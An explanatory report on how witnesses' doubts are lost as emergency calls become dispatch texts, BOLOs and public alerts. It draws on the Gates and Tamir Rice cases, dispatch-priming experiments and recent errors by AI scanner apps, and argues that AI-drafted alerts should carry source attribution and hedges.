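# Expressing uncertainty in AI-drafted emergency and police alerts

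## What is an operational alert, and what part does AI play in writing it?

An operational alert is a short message that tells responders or the public about a live incident so they can act at once. Examples include a dispatcher's text to a patrol car and a university's message telling students to lock their doors. The writers rarely saw the incident themselves, so they work from what a witness told a call-taker, radio traffic or camera footage. AI software now does part of this work by transcribing and summarising calls and drafting text.

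Witnesses are often unsure, and their doubt can be lost before an alert reaches its reader. In an invented example, a woman outside a pharmacy tells the emergency operator that a man has just run out of the shop: "I think he had a gun, something black in his hand anyway. Grey hoodie, maybe blue. He went towards the station." Four minutes later, the officers driving there read: "Male, grey hoodie, armed with handgun, at train station." Nobody lied or learned anything new in those four minutes, but the alert leaves out "I think" and "maybe blue", and it puts the man at the station when the caller said only that he went towards it.

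### The main kinds of alert

Most dispatch text comes from computer-aided dispatch (CAD), the system call-takers use to record and classify emergency calls. A BOLO ("be on the lookout") is a police notice describing a person or vehicle to find. Colleges send campus alerts to students and staff. In the United States, officials can also send a Wireless Emergency Alert (WEA), a short warning to phones in a chosen area. Scanner apps are private services that monitor emergency radio traffic and notify their users about it without a public authority's backing.

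| Alert | Who reads it | What readers do, and how fast | Room for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch text | Police, fire and ambulance crews on their way | Choose a route and an approach, within seconds and often while driving | A few lines on a screen, or one radio message |
| BOLO | Officers on patrol, sometimes in several agencies | Compare it with people and cars they pass, for hours or days | A paragraph or a completed form |
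| Campus alert | Students and staff | Lock a door, leave or stay away, within minutes | A text message or two |
| WEA | Anyone with a suitable phone in the area | Take shelter, leave or watch for someone, within minutes | 360 characters, or 90 on older phones |
| Scanner-app notification | App users near the reported incident | Avoid the street, or share the post | A headline, with a summary behind it |

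Expressing doubt takes up space in an alert. The phrase "according to one caller, who was not certain" uses 44 characters, about an eighth of a full-length WEA and nearly half of a 90-character one. A BOLO has more space, but its format can also lead the writer to leave doubt out. The Mississippi Department of Public Safety has a form for Blue Alerts, which are lookout notices for people suspected of killing or badly hurting a police officer. It has blanks for race, sex, age, height, weight, eyes, hair and distinguishing marks, then for the place and time of the last sighting, the clothing and the vehicle. The form has "may be traveling in" printed before the vehicle, but only "was wearing" before the clothing. An officer filling it in from the pharmacy call would have to fit "maybe blue" into the clothing blank.

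### From the witness to the reader

Even without AI, what a caller says passes through several people before it reaches an officer. According to *Axon 911* (2026), by Prepared, a call lasts between ninety seconds and four minutes, the call-taker types what matters into the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system, a dispatcher passes it on over the radio, and the officer ends up with "a summary of a summary". Prepared makes AI for emergency centres and belongs to Axon, the American maker of Tasers and body cameras. Its account is a sales pitch, but the process it describes is easy to recognise. Each person keeps what seems important and drops the rest, and a call-taker typing fast will seldom think a caller's "I think" is important enough to keep.

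AI products now cover nearly every step. Software first transcribes the call live and translates it if the caller speaks another language. It then extracts details from the conversation and enters them into fields. Prepared says its software extracts details including names, locations, vehicle descriptions and weapons. *Dispatcher Assist Suite*, a March 2026 brochure from Motorola Solutions, Axon's main rival in this market, advertises forms that automatically fill in the address and incident type, and flags for words such as "gun".

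A qualifier is probably easiest to lose during extraction. If a caller says "I think it was a handgun", a field labelled "weapon" can hold "handgun" but has no obvious place for "I think". A flag that responded only to the word "gun" would also be triggered by a caller who said "I didn't see a gun".

Prepared's software writes a summary before the call ends, which the call-taker can push into the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system. Motorola's suite transcribes radio traffic and offers "comment parsing", which scans dispatchers' notes for people and vehicles, creates records for them and runs background checks automatically. Officers can also get call information directly. In June, Motorola Solutions (2026) announced that crews in the field could listen to a live emergency call, see highlighted keywords and read either a summary or the full transcript. Axon promises on its product page for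 Axon 911, the platform built around Prepared, that caller audio, AI summaries and location will reach command and field teams "before CAD updates reach the field".

AI can also draft the finished alert. Axon has announced that Axon Assistant, which officers use on body cameras, phones and Axon's evidence system, will help an officer create a BOLO (*Axon Tackles Public Safety's Data Overload With Three New AI Tools*, The Critical Communications Review, 2026).

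Prepared argues that a single platform stops information from degrading at handoffs by eliminating the handoffs. This is partly right. An officer who can play the call can hear the caller hesitate, which a typed note would not convey, and fewer people retelling the story means fewer chances to garble it. But a summary is still a retelling, whether a person or software writes it, and an officer who is driving is more likely to glance at a two-line summary than to read a transcript. A shared platform also spreads mistakes further. If the software wrongly enters "handgun" in a field, the same word can appear in the CAD record, the summary and the BOLO, making it look as if three sources had confirmed it.

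Claims about how well these tools work come mostly from their vendors. Prepared calls its presence in more than 1,000 agencies "operational proof at scale", but a customer count measures sales, not performance. Neither Prepared nor Motorola's brochure gives an error rate for the details the tools extract. The count is also inconsistent. In April Prepared claimed the 1,000 agencies for itself, but in *Reimagining 911* (Peluso, 2026), a trade magazine report from August, the head of Axon 911 gives "over 1,000" as the total for Prepared and Carbyne, a call-handling company that Axon also bought. He adds that the two process more than 80 million calls a year. The trade article *Axon 911 Unlocks Faster, Smarter Emergency Response* noted that Axon supplied neither a deployment timeline nor adoption figures for the combined product.

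Carey (2026), in *Survey*, draws on the answers of 740 emergency communications professionals and reports that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The figure includes centres that are only looking at the software as well as those that depend on it every day. The respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Holcomb, writing for the US cybersecurity agency CISA in *SAFECOM and National Council of Statewide Interoperability Coordinators (NCSWIC) develop Artificial Intelligence*, says that centres are adopting AI gradually, as a decision-support tool, and that it needs significant evaluation first.

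### Who checks the text before it goes out

Axon and Motorola both promise that a person stays in charge. On a question-and-answer page about its AI products, Axon (2026) writes that "final actions remain with the officer" who uses Axon Assistant. Motorola Solutions' *Assist AI*, a brochure from November 2025, describes the company's systems as "always advisory". On these terms, an AI-written BOLO is a draft that an officer reads, corrects if necessary and sends.

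The value of that step depends on what the officer compares the draft with. An officer who rereads only the draft will catch a misspelt street but not a missing "I think", because the sentence is complete without it. Noticing the omission requires reading the transcript or listening to the call again, and vendors market these tools as saving that time. In *Motorola Solutions Launches Role-Based AI Assist Suites for Public Safety Agencies* (2026), a county administrator in Florida praises live transcripts and summaries because staff "don't have to lose time checking the details". He may only have meant that staff no longer have to search for information, but the remark is uncomfortable because the safeguard consists of checking the details.

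Some functions leave little room for a human check. Motorola Solutions' *Mission-critical. AI-powered* advertises comment parsing as a way to update CAD and responders simultaneously, and the same page advertises prompts that require human verification. Automation goes further with non-emergency calls. Peluso reports that Axon's software in Fort Worth, Texas, already handles thousands of them a month, from answering the call to completing the request for service. The founder of Hyper, a company that Motorola bought this year, told Peluso that some types of call could go straight to dispatch with no human involved, and gave a car broken into overnight as his example of a routine call. But a caller on a non-emergency line can still give a wrong description of a suspect.

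Scanner apps publish alerts with the least review. 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* reports that AI-written alerts went live on the crime app Citizen before staff added context and removed private details. A spokesperson for CrimeRadar, a similar app, told the Athol Daily News, a Massachusetts newspaper, that the company checks addresses automatically, runs posts through further AI systems and sends particularly sensitive incidents, such as those involving children, to human reviewers. A post comes down if enough users complain, but by then people have read it. Both apps have published serious errors. CrimeRadar's store listing, TownTalk Labs' *CrimeRadar by TownTalk*, warns that its content is "not an official report or verified information". This warning applies equally to every alert, so it cannot help readers tell which alerts are reliable.

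If an officer or dispatcher will review the draft, the drafting system can flag a doubtful detail, such as "handgun", and the reviewer can replay the call or phone the witness again to check it. Without a reviewer, the system has to state the doubt in the alert itself or leave the detail out.

### Where the doubt comes from

Motorola states on its product page that 50% of officers frequently arrive at a scene that isn't as described. The company sells a remedy for this problem, and the page doesn't explain where the number comes from. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show why the scene differed from the description, and different causes would need different fixes.

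Source uncertainty is doubt about whether the witness, caller or sensor was right. The woman outside the pharmacy saw something black for a second, and it may have been a phone. Better transcription doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because even a perfect transcript of her call only records what she thought she saw.

Processing uncertainty is doubt about whether transcription, merging or drafting changed what the source said. In April 2026 the police chief of Orange, Massachusetts, radioed for a car to check whether a particular person was at the town hall. The Athol Daily News reports that CrimeRadar's software turned the person's name into "shooter at Town Hall". The chief had made no mistake, and anyone who replayed the radio call could have found the error. Transcription accuracy depends heavily on sound quality. Axon's (2026) user guide to its Auto-Transcribe software gives an average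 accuracy of 80%, rising to the high 90s as the audio gets clearer. Those figures are for body-camera and interview recordings, so they are at best a rough guide to accuracy on panicked phone calls or noisy radio.

Staleness is the chance that a detail was true when reported but no longer is. The man was running towards the station at 9:02, but by 9:10 he could be on a train and have thrown away the hoodie. This can happen even if the witness was careful and the transcript is flawless. Readers need a newer sighting, or at least the time of the old one.

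Several kinds of doubt can affect the same detail at once, and "possibly armed" doesn't show which kind is meant. An officer who knows that the audio was bad can ask the dispatcher to replay it, but replaying the call won't resolve the doubt if the caller only caught a glimpse.

Writers can show doubt in a few ways, including hedges and attribution. A hedge weakens a claim with words such as "possibly" or "appears to". Attribution says who or what a detail comes from, as in "the caller says". The two aren't interchangeable, though people often treat them that way. If a caller is unsure whether she saw a gun, "caller says he had a gun" gives the source but leaves out her doubt, while "caller thinks she saw a gun" includes both.

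A model can also output an estimate, in words or numbers, of how likely its own output is to be correct. This is called verbalized confidence, and it can appear in the sentence itself or in a coded field beside the detail. The estimates are calibrated if they match how often the details prove true. For example, about 60% of the details marked as 60% likely should turn out to be correct. Checking calibration requires many incidents with known outcomes.

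### Why features, location and threat level need separate treatment

The alert about the pharmacy contains a description, a place and a weapon. An error in each does a different kind of harm.

A wrong detail in an alert can lead officers to the wrong person. If the alert describes a blue hoodie as grey, officers will look for men in grey hoodies near the station and may miss the man they want. Leaving the colour out also causes a problem, because "male in a hoodie" fits many more men on the platform and gives officers a reason to stop them.

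A wrong location sends help away from where it is needed. In a public alert, it can also frighten a town where nothing has happened. CrimeRadar, for example, reported a shooting in Columbia, Missouri, and according to KBIA (2025) it attributed the report to dispatches from other counties. Software can test part of a location before anyone sets off, which is an advantage over the other details. Motorola's *Assist AI* brochure describes comparing a spoken address with an authoritative map database. That comparison can show that the address exists, but not that the man is there.

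A wrong threat level leads to the wrong amount of force. Officers who read "armed with handgun" may arrive with guns drawn and mistake a phone for a weapon, but if the alert doesn't mention a weapon, they may walk up to a man who has one. Omitting the detail is therefore no safer by default than stating it as certain. A false report of a weapon is also harder to discover on the spot than a wrong address, which a crew often notices within a minute. Officers who see no gun cannot conclude that there isn't one, so they may keep treating the man as armed until somebody has searched him.

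## What happens when a caller's doubt does not reach the responder?

At 12:43 pm on 16 July 2009, a woman in Cambridge, Massachusetts, called 911 about two men who had pushed their way into a house on Ware Street. One of them was Henry Louis Gates Jr., a Harvard professor who lived there. He had come back from a trip abroad to find the front door jammed, and his driver had helped him force it open. The dispatcher sent Sergeant James Crowley to the house, and six minutes later Crowley arrested Gates for "loud and tumultuous behavior".

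The arrest set off a national argument about race and policing, most of it about what the two men did once they met. *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public* (Gillooly, 2020) examines the minutes before they met. Gillooly, a sociologist who had worked as a 911 call-taker, transcribed the call and the radio traffic, including pauses and breaths. Her method, conversation analysis, treats such details as evidence of how speakers understand each other.

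### From "two gentlemen" to two suspects

The caller began by saying she didn't know what was happening. An older woman had noticed "two gentlemen" trying to get into the house. They "kinda had to barge in" and broke the screen door. When the caller went closer, she saw two suitcases, so she wasn't sure whether the men lived there.

The call-taker asked the caller whether she thought the men might have been breaking in. She said she had no idea. He asked whether it was at least possible and, before she could answer, whether they had kicked the door. She said no, they were pushing it. He asked what the suitcases had to do with anything, and she replied that she was only saying what she saw. He then asked which apartment "they broke into", although she had never agreed that there was a break-in. She told him it was a house. He did not follow up when she suggested for the second time that the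 men might live there and "just had a hard time with their key".

The dispatcher then sent Crowley to "a possible B and E in progress" (breaking and entering), saying that two "SPs" (suspects) had "barged their way" into the home and had suitcases.

Nearly everything in that message came from the call, so a supervisor checking it fact by fact might have approved it. The caller did say "barge", but she said the men "kinda had to", which fits a jammed door. She mentioned the suitcases as a reason to think the men lived there. Without that explanation, the suitcases sound like something to carry stolen goods in. This is certainty distortion, a change in how certain a claim sounds when a text is rewritten, and language models can cause it too.

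The message to Crowley described the break-in as "possible," which marked it as unconfirmed, but left out the specific alternative explanation the caller had offered. The dispatcher also didn't say who was reporting. Gillooly points to a moment when an officer asked for the caller to come to the front door, and the dispatcher had to explain that the caller was a witness who didn't live there. Until then, the officer may have thought the caller was inside the house with two burglars.

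Crowley drove the wrong way down a one-way street to get there quickly. He later told a review committee that he had "legitimate concerns about safety and security" in the first few minutes, and the committee concluded that these concerns contributed to his abrupt manner. The recordings show what the call-taker and dispatcher left out, but they can't establish that the omission caused the arrest. Gillooly acknowledges that nobody can know whether Crowley would have behaved differently if he had heard that the men might live there.

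### Why the call-taker had to pick a crime

Call-takers using CAD have to classify what a caller says as one of a fixed list of incident types, each of which carries a priority. For the Ware Street call, Gillooly identifies three plausible choices: breaking and entering, a lower-priority "suspicious circumstance", and a "citizen assist", which ranks lower still. "Suspicious circumstance" was closest to the caller's account, but choosing it would have given a lower priority to a possible burglary in progress.

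The incident type affects how many cars go, how fast they drive and what the officers expect to find. A call-taker who wants a quick response just in case has to choose an incident type that makes the crime sound more likely than the caller did. The model call-taking policies of the National Emergency Number Association, an American professional body, list the information to collect but give no guidance for when the caller is unsure.

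Gillooly proposes adding fields to computer-aided dispatch (CAD) systems that prompt call-takers to record uncertainty. In the simplest version, a call-taker would tick a box when someone reporting a high-priority incident sounds very unsure, to warn the dispatcher and police that the classification may be too high. Ticking the box takes a second, and the dispatcher can easily relay the warning by radio.

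Another limitation is that one box covers the whole call. The Ware Street caller was sure about the suitcases and the shoulder against the door, but she didn't know whether the men lived there. An officer who saw a ticked box would know that something was doubtful but not what to check. With the note "Caller says they may live there", Crowley would have known what to ask first. A call-taker might not have time to type a note like that beside each doubtful detail, but software could draft them from a transcript. Gillooly didn't test the box, and a more detailed field would need testing as well.

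She also recommends changing the questions call-takers ask. Medical dispatchers often follow scripts, while police call-takers largely improvise, so another call-taker might have asked first whether the men were locked out. She cites a study of medical centres where call-takers using scripted questions correctly coded 98.5% of calls about "obvious" or "expected" deaths. Police scripts are unlikely to do as well, because it is usually easier to tell whether a person has died than whether a man pushing at a door is a burglar. But a script could at least stop a call-taker from asking only about the crime he already suspects.

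### The Tamir Rice call

On 22 November 2014, a man called 911 about a "guy with a pistol" who was pointing it at people in a Cleveland playground. He gave a detailed description and said that the person was "probably a juvenile" and the gun was "probably fake", though he called the scene very frightening. The person was Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with a toy airsoft pistol.

When it closed its investigation, the US Justice Department described what happened next. The dispatcher broadcast the call as "Code 1", the highest priority. Officers Frank Garmback and Timothy Loehmann heard that a black male in a camouflage hat and a grey jacket with black sleeves was sitting on a swing, and that he "keeps pulling a gun out of his pants and pointing it at people". They heard neither of the caller's doubts, so they believed that a grown man was threatening people, presumably including children, with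 a real gun. Loehmann shot Tamir less than two seconds after opening the car door.

The caller's doubts never reached the dispatcher, who therefore couldn't have broadcast them. According to CBS News' *911 dispatcher, police officer suspended for roles in Tamir Rice shooting*, the city's disciplinary charges accused the call-taker of failing to pass them on. The city suspended the call-taker for eight days.

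The message was also out of date, because Tamir had left the swing and was sitting at a picnic table under a gazebo by the time the car arrived. The officers still identified him because his clothes matched and nobody else was nearby. The correct description of his clothes may have made the rest of the message more believable, although it had no bearing on whether the gun was real.

Timothy McGinty, the county prosecutor at the time, said the shooting might have been avoided if the officers had received the caller's information. But it might have made no difference in the last two seconds, because an officer who has heard "probably fake" still has to allow for a real weapon. The toy looked almost exactly like a real .45 pistol, and Tamir was 5 feet 7 inches tall and weighed 195 pounds. Both officers said they saw him reach for the gun, and the video is too poor to show whether he did.

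The caller's doubts would have been more likely to make a difference earlier, while the officers were deciding how to approach. Garmback drove across the park towards the gazebo and braked, and the car slid about 40 feet on the wet ground before stopping a short distance from Tamir. The city later accused him of driving too close. Officers who expected a child with a toy might have stopped farther away and called out to him from behind the car.

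### Taylor's simulator experiment

Taylor (2020), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, tested how much officers rely on what dispatch tells them. He recruited 306 serving officers, with an average of 11 years on the job, from 18 agencies in two states. Each stood with a laser pistol in front of a blank simulator screen.

Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes an experiment in which all the officers heard the same audio call about a "possible trespass in progress". An unfamiliar white man was walking around a house and "peering in the windows", and the dispatcher described his clothes. A control group of 100 heard nothing more. The others also heard a randomly chosen update, either "subject appears to be holding a gun" or "subject appears to be talking on a cell phone".

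The officers then watched a video of a man who fitted the description, with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he pulled out his right hand. About half of the officers saw him point a phone at them as if to film them, and the rest saw him point a handgun.

| What officers heard after the basic call | Shot the man who drew a phone | Shot the man who drew a gun |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 28% | 100% |
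| "Appears to be holding a gun" | 62% | 100% |
| "Appears to be talking on a cell phone" | 6% | 100% |

One sentence, the gun message, more than doubled the rate of mistaken shootings, and a different sentence cut it by more than three-quarters. The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Only about fifty officers saw each combination of message and object, so the 6% represents about three people. A rough calculation from those group sizes suggests that the gun message raised the rate by between 16 and 52 percentage points.

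The gun message in Taylor's experiment was already hedged. Its wording, "appears to be holding a gun", is close to what a careful dispatcher might say, and most officers who heard it still shot a man holding a phone. The experiment can't show whether the hedge reduced errors, because no group heard "subject is holding a gun". Nobody knows whether that version would have produced 62% errors, 80% or some other figure. No group heard a fuller statement of doubt either, such as "caller saw a dark object and isn't sure it was a gun". Taylor measured the effect of mentioning a gun, and testing different ways to word the mention would need more groups and probably more officers.

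The experiment also provides little evidence on how a true warning helps. All the officers who faced a gun fired, whatever they had heard, so the warning could not have improved their decisions. It may have made them fire sooner, and on the street a delay could get an officer killed. Taylor observed that officers who expected a phone "shot much later" when the man drew a gun, though Police1 presents this as anecdotal.

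A later experiment did not find the effect. In *Virtual reality for law enforcement training*, Potts, Hawken and colleagues (2022) gave headsets and controller guns to 77 volunteers at a policing conference, about half of whom worked in law enforcement. The volunteers responded to calls about a man acting strangely, who held either a gun or a phone, with or without a priming message. The message had no significant effect on their responses. With so few people spread over four conditions, the experiment could have missed even a large difference, so its result weakens Taylor's only slightly, but it does make a larger repeat of his experiment more desirable.

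### How a weapon warning affects what people see

Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (2018), used a simpler task that let them collect many decisions from each person. Each photograph showed a man holding either a handgun or a harmless object such as a wallet or a soda can, and participants had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Before each photograph, they saw a short message for two seconds. It always gave the man's race correctly, and half the time it also described him as armed. The "armed" messages were right 75% of the time, and the researchers warned participants that this information would "generally (but not always) be correct".

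The team ran the task with 51 officers and 102 students, then repeated it with new groups. The repeat included 100 officers, about half of whom saw the messages. When a message wrongly described a man as armed, these officers chose to shoot him 21.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% when the message didn't mention a weapon. Correct warnings reduced errors, with officers failing to shoot 14.5% of armed men after a warning and 25.0% without one.

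On those figures, every 100 warnings prevented about eight failures to shoot an armed man and caused about two mistaken shootings. Comparing the two numbers directly treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which many people would dispute. The comparison also makes the warnings look somewhat better than they were, because messages that didn't mention a weapon also gave participants a clue. Only a quarter of the men who appeared after such a message were armed, so participants who noticed the pattern had reason to expect a harmless object.

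Johnson and colleagues then investigated which part of the decision the warning affected. They used the drift diffusion model, which treats a choice between two options as a running total of evidence that moves between two boundaries, 0 for "don't shoot" and α for "shoot". The total starts at β × α, where β is a fraction between 0 and 1. A β above 0.5 means that the person leans towards shooting before seeing the picture. As the person looks at the object, the total drifts up or down at an average rate δ, with random noise, until it reaches a boundary and the person responds. The fourth quantity, τ, is the time spent on everything else, such as moving a finger. Researchers can estimate all four from people's choices and response times.

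The word "armed" lowered β, the starting bias toward shooting, by about 0.07 among officers in both experiments, although the obvious prediction was that it would raise it. Officers therefore began slightly more inclined not to shoot. The warning did its harm through δ, the rate at which evidence built up. Evidence for shooting built up faster when the man really had a gun, and evidence for holding fire built up more slowly when he had a wallet or a can.

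Johnson and colleagues suggest that participants knew some warnings were false and overcorrected before the picture appeared. Once they saw it, they may have asked "is the person holding a gun?" rather than "what object is that person holding?" The researchers present this as speculation, but it fits the accounts of several officers and students, who said they had tried to ignore the warnings. Their error rates show that they didn't succeed.

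If that explanation is right, a general caution about reliability has a limited effect. All the participants knew that a warning might be wrong, and false warnings still increased mistaken shootings. The task had no group without the caution, so the caution may still have prevented some errors. The caution was also the same for every message. The experiment didn't test a caller's specific doubt about a specific gun, which would give an officer a reason to look harder at that object.

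Johnson and colleagues recommend that dispatchers ask callers how confident they are, particularly about weapons, and pass the answer to officers. Officers could then consider how likely the threat is as well as how serious it would be. The researchers note, however, that some callers invent a weapon to get a faster response and are unlikely to admit to any doubt.

### The same call, answered by a different person

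Answering a real call is very different from pressing a button in a laboratory. In *Lights and Sirens*, Gillooly (2022) used dispatch records to test whether call-takers' judgements affect what officers perceive at the scene. She analysed 20,764 calls about mental-health crises and public assaults at a centre in southeast Michigan. These calls leave a lot to the call-taker's discretion. Grant reports in a profile of Gillooly that a call-taker may have seconds to decide whether a mental-health call is a "suicidal subject", a "welfare check" or an "emotionally disturbed person", each with a different priority.

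High-priority calls probably involve more dangerous incidents than low-priority ones, so simply comparing the two groups would prove little about the effect of priority. Gillooly found that some call-takers gave high priority to the same kinds of call more often than their colleagues did, a tendency she named "alarmism". Callers can't choose who answers, so calls reached alarmist and calmer call-takers almost at random. This let her estimate what happened when a call got a higher priority only because of who answered, an approach economists call an instrumental-variable design.

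The officers' own judgements followed the call-taker's. They were about 42 percentage points more likely to code an incident as high priority at the scene if dispatch had done so, or about three times as likely relative to the average. The study covered 31 call-takers. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American research organisation, reports in its summary that police were six times as likely to give a mental-health call high priority if an alarmist call-taker had classified it, and twice as likely for an assault.

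This is the best evidence that escalation in the dispatch centre affects real police work, but it has two weaknesses. Gillooly measured the code that officers entered, and some of them may have kept the dispatcher's code because changing it was a nuisance. An alarmist call-taker probably also writes more alarming notes, so the design can't separate the effect of the code from that of the notes. The study also doesn't show that alarmism leads to more force, though the Council considers this plausible and calls for more research.

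Call-takers may also escalate calls about some people more than calls about others. In *Coding Bias*, Pandey (2024) studied calls potentially involving a gun in Columbus, Ohio. She used a language model to group call summaries that described similar situations, then compared calls from the same police precinct. In domestic conflicts with a gun threat, call-takers and dispatchers were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use the code "person with a gun" when the individual involved was non-white. In behavioural-health crises, the difference was 6.2 points.

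The code greatly affects the response. "Person with a gun" calls for at least two officers, one of them trained with a shotgun or rifle, along with a sergeant and a helicopter. "Suicide attempt" calls for two officers, one with crisis training. Pandey's paper is a preliminary draft and relies on the call-takers' own summaries. If a call-taker's bias affected the summary as well as the code, her method would miss some of that bias. The summaries may also omit things the call-taker heard, such as panic in the caller's voice, that would justify a higher code.

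Officers may not correct for such bias when they arrive. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, students showed racial bias when they had no advance information, but the bias disappeared when a message gave the man's race beforehand. A newer study, *Modeling police officers’ deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator*, tested 659 Milwaukee officers with video scenarios and realistic handgun responses. The officers were more likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones, but only when the suspects weren't behaving antagonistically.

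### The case for assuming the worst

Call-takers have understandable reasons to treat a doubtful threat as a real one. Gillooly calls their approach "minimax", which means choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. She borrows the idea from research on police officers, who distinguish between being wrong and being "disastrously wrong". Sending three cars to a man locked out of his house wastes some of the centre's time, but a call-taker who sends nobody to a burglary may face discipline and a lawsuit if the burglar attacks someone. According to Gillooly, training often teaches call-takers to prefer the larger response.

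The experiments give this argument some support. After a true warning, officers in the photograph task were less likely to fail to shoot an armed man, and Taylor's officers apparently reacted late to a gun when they expected a phone. Too little urgency can also harm the person who needs help. Gillooly recounts a case from the 1970s in which a dispatcher didn't tell a patrol officer that a call was an emergency. The officer arrived without lights or sirens and found a child bleeding badly from a cut arm.

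The weak point is the assumption that overreaction does little harm. Taylor's gun message raised mistaken shootings from 28% to 62%, so the worst outcome of a false warning is also a death. Gillooly cites a count of 153 police killings of unarmed civilians in 2015, of which 83 began with a 911 call. The count doesn't show how many of those calls were exaggerated, but it suggests that an unnecessary armed response is more than a minor inconvenience.

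Minimax reasoning also ignores probability. A call-taker who plans only for the worst case will treat "he has a gun" and "he has a gun, probably fake" the same way, because a real gun is possible in both. The word "probably" then has no effect on the decision, even though it may be the most useful thing the caller said.

Escalation is common enough for these harms to add up. In studies published between the 1970s and the 1990s, officers at some centres downgraded 20% to 40% of crime calls after reaching the scene. These figures are old, and not all of the downgrades were call-takers' mistakes, since an officer at the scene knows more than anyone could have learned over the phone. Still, officers who regularly find less serious incidents than dispatch described may start to discount calls marked urgent, including those that really are.

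Fear of liability can push dispatchers towards escalation, but it also gives them a reason to pass on a caller's doubts. Cleveland suspended the call-taker in the Tamir Rice case for leaving out the caller's doubts, and CBS News reports that the city paid Rice's family $6 million to settle a federal lawsuit. The settlement covered the shooting as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the omission added to the sum. But if a dispatch centre leaves out doubt to protect itself, the recording of the call will show what it left out.

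Much of the argument for escalation concerns how many officers to send and how quickly, and it doesn't require hiding the caller's doubt from them. CAD makes choosing the response and describing the event look like one decision because the same incident type does both. A dispatcher, or a model drafting the dispatch text, can keep the high priority and still report what the caller was unsure about. Cleveland's dispatch center could have sent the same car just as fast and added "probably a juvenile, probably fake".

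## What mistakes have AI-generated alerts made?

In Cambridge and Cleveland, people left out the callers' doubts. Most of what the public knows about similar mistakes by AI comes from scanner apps, because the apps publish alerts to everyone nearby and local police complain when one is false. An error in an AI-written dispatch summary or BOLO usually stays in the agency's files.

In Mother Jones's *It Creates a Culture of Fear* (2019), a spokesperson for the alert app Citizen said that analysts, including former journalists and first responders, chose which incidents went into the app, and that the app labeled unconfirmed reports as unconfirmed. By 2025, software was sending the first notification by itself. "Speed was the name of the game," one source told 404 Media. In one case, the software changed "motor vehicle accident" to "murder vehicle accident".

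### How radio traffic becomes a notification

CrimeRadar uses audio from Broadcastify, which streams what volunteers' radio scanners pick up. KD0FEO, a volunteer in Minnesota, complained about the app on a forum for radio hobbyists, under the title *CrimeRadar*. Broadcastify's head, Lindsay Blanton, replied that CrimeRadar and a rival app, NewsBreak, had a licence to use the audio.

Blanton has also built a similar system, Radiant Glow. Posting as blantonl, in *Announcing Incident Source and Project Radiant Glow*, he describes software that takes in radio traffic, classifies incidents and joins related transmissions into a single thread. CrimeRadar's public descriptions of its app fit the same outline:

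1. Capture: receivers record radio traffic, and the app collects the recordings.
2. Transcription: speech recognition turns the audio into text.
3. Summary: software groups the transmissions that seem to concern one incident, gives it a type and writes a headline and a few sentences.
4. Location: software finds an address or place name and puts the incident on a map.
5. Push: the app notifies users near that point.

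A mistake at one step carries through to later steps, and it tends to look more credible at each one. A garbled transcript might make a reader suspicious, but the garbling no longer shows once the transcript has become a grammatical headline with a pin on a map.

### Drills, mixed channels and an old post

On 30 January 2026, some residents of Frederick, Colorado, received a notification that firefighters were battling a "commercial blaze" downtown. Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO* reports that the local fire district said an AI app had misinterpreted a training exercise. Somebody in the building replied on Facebook that nothing was going on. The district couldn't confirm which app had sent the notification, but CrimeRadar had a post describing a fire downtown. Fire and police departments rehearse emergencies over the radio, and everyone taking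 part knows that it's a drill. The transcript may well have been accurate, but the error arose when the software captured the drill with nothing to mark it as one.

In Waco, Texas, an app that KXXV doesn't name reported that an officer had been injured in a shooting, but the shooting was a training exercise. KXXV's *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts* quotes a police spokesperson who said the app had merged traffic from a back channel and the main channel. The app probably made two errors, one in capturing the traffic and one in grouping it, which made the exercise traffic part of what looked like a live incident.

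Broadcastify supplies two kinds of audio, which have different weaknesses. Its older feeds often combine several channels, so police, fire and ambulance clips can play back to back. A volunteer in the thread started by KD0FEO said this throws the AI "way off". Broadcastify's newer service, Calls, keeps the channels separate, which should make incidents harder to mix up. But Calls also carried the tactical channels that some departments use for training. KD0FEO counted two false alerts in one week from fire training in the Minnesota area, and local people wrote to ask what was happening.

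AI systems can also pick up bad information from sources other than radio. In autumn 2025 the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, which uses an AI service called Samdesk, sent an alert about an active shooter at a federal facility in Boulder, Colorado. A police spokesperson told Firehouse that the AI had scraped the information from an old online post. The information was so badly out of date that even an accurate summary of the post would have caused a panic.

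### Words the software got wrong

The best-known error happened in Bend, Oregon, in late 2025, when a police officer accidentally set off an alarm while at "Shop with a Cop", a holiday event where officers take children toy shopping. Tangermann, in *AI Is Mangling Police Radio Chatter, Posting It Online as Ridiculous Misinformation*, quotes Sheila Miller, the police communications manager, who explained that the AI software turned the event's name into "shot with a cop" and then suggested that somebody had shot an officer on duty. Miller said this was especially frightening for officers' families.

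The Athol Daily News found the recording murky but clear enough to make out "Shop with a Cop". It also identified the alarm as a "man down" alarm, which may help explain the mistake. An officer's emergency alarm and the word "shot" fit together, so a later plausibility check would probably have missed the mistake, though someone who knew about the event would have caught it at once.

In Orange, Massachusetts, the software turned a person's name in the police chief's radio call into "shooter at Town Hall". Someone posted the false report on social media, a dispatcher in neighbouring Athol told the Athol police chief, and he phoned the chief in Orange. CrimeRadar's spokesperson said that the report had not met the app's "escalation criteria for high-stakes incidents". The company didn't explain the criteria, but a report of a shooter at a town hall seems clearly high-stakes. The other safeguard,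 removing reports after users complain, failed because nobody complained through the app.

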